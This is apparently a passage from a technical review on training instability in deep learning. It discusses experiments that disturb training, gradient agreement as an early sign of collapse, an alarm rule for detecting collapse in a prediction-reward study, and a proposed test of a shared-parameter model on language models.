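In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately disturbed training to study failures directly. One brief jump in the learning rate permanently ruined PPO's training on a simulated running robot, but not that of two other algorithms with similar scores. In language models, they tested jumps in the learning rate, noise in the weights and reversed gradients. After each disturbance, gradients from different batches abruptly stopped pointing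 in similar directions. This loss of alignment looked similar across disturbances, although the later behaviour differed widely.

Zhang and colleagues take the similarity as evidence of a shared boundary of instability. The similarity also means that a fall in gradient agreement is little help in identifying the cause. They trained a network to summarise several training signals in a few numbers, and in runs that collapsed, these numbers drifted before the collapse. They found this only in hindsight and don't claim that the summary can be used to predict a failure.

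In the prediction-reward study, the author used the proposed mechanism to choose the signals for a simpler rule. The rule raised an alarm when the variety of the agent's choices had fallen, its predictions were at least 95% accurate and its episodes lasted at least 95% of the maximum length. With thresholds set on four collapsed runs, it flagged three others 73, 53 and 13 steps before they collapsed, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. The rule should be useless for most other failures, but a summary learned from many signals might still detect that something is wrong.

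Measurements of large runs could in turn test whether a small model has the right variable. In Ding's model, a single shared parameter pulls many questions towards one answer. After a language model collapses on Hwang and Hwang's 64 multiple-choice questions, one could remove the largest component of each weight change and check whether the model still answers the questions with the same letter. If its answers varied again, and removing a random component of similar size did not have this effect, the shared parameter would have a measurable counterpart in the language model.
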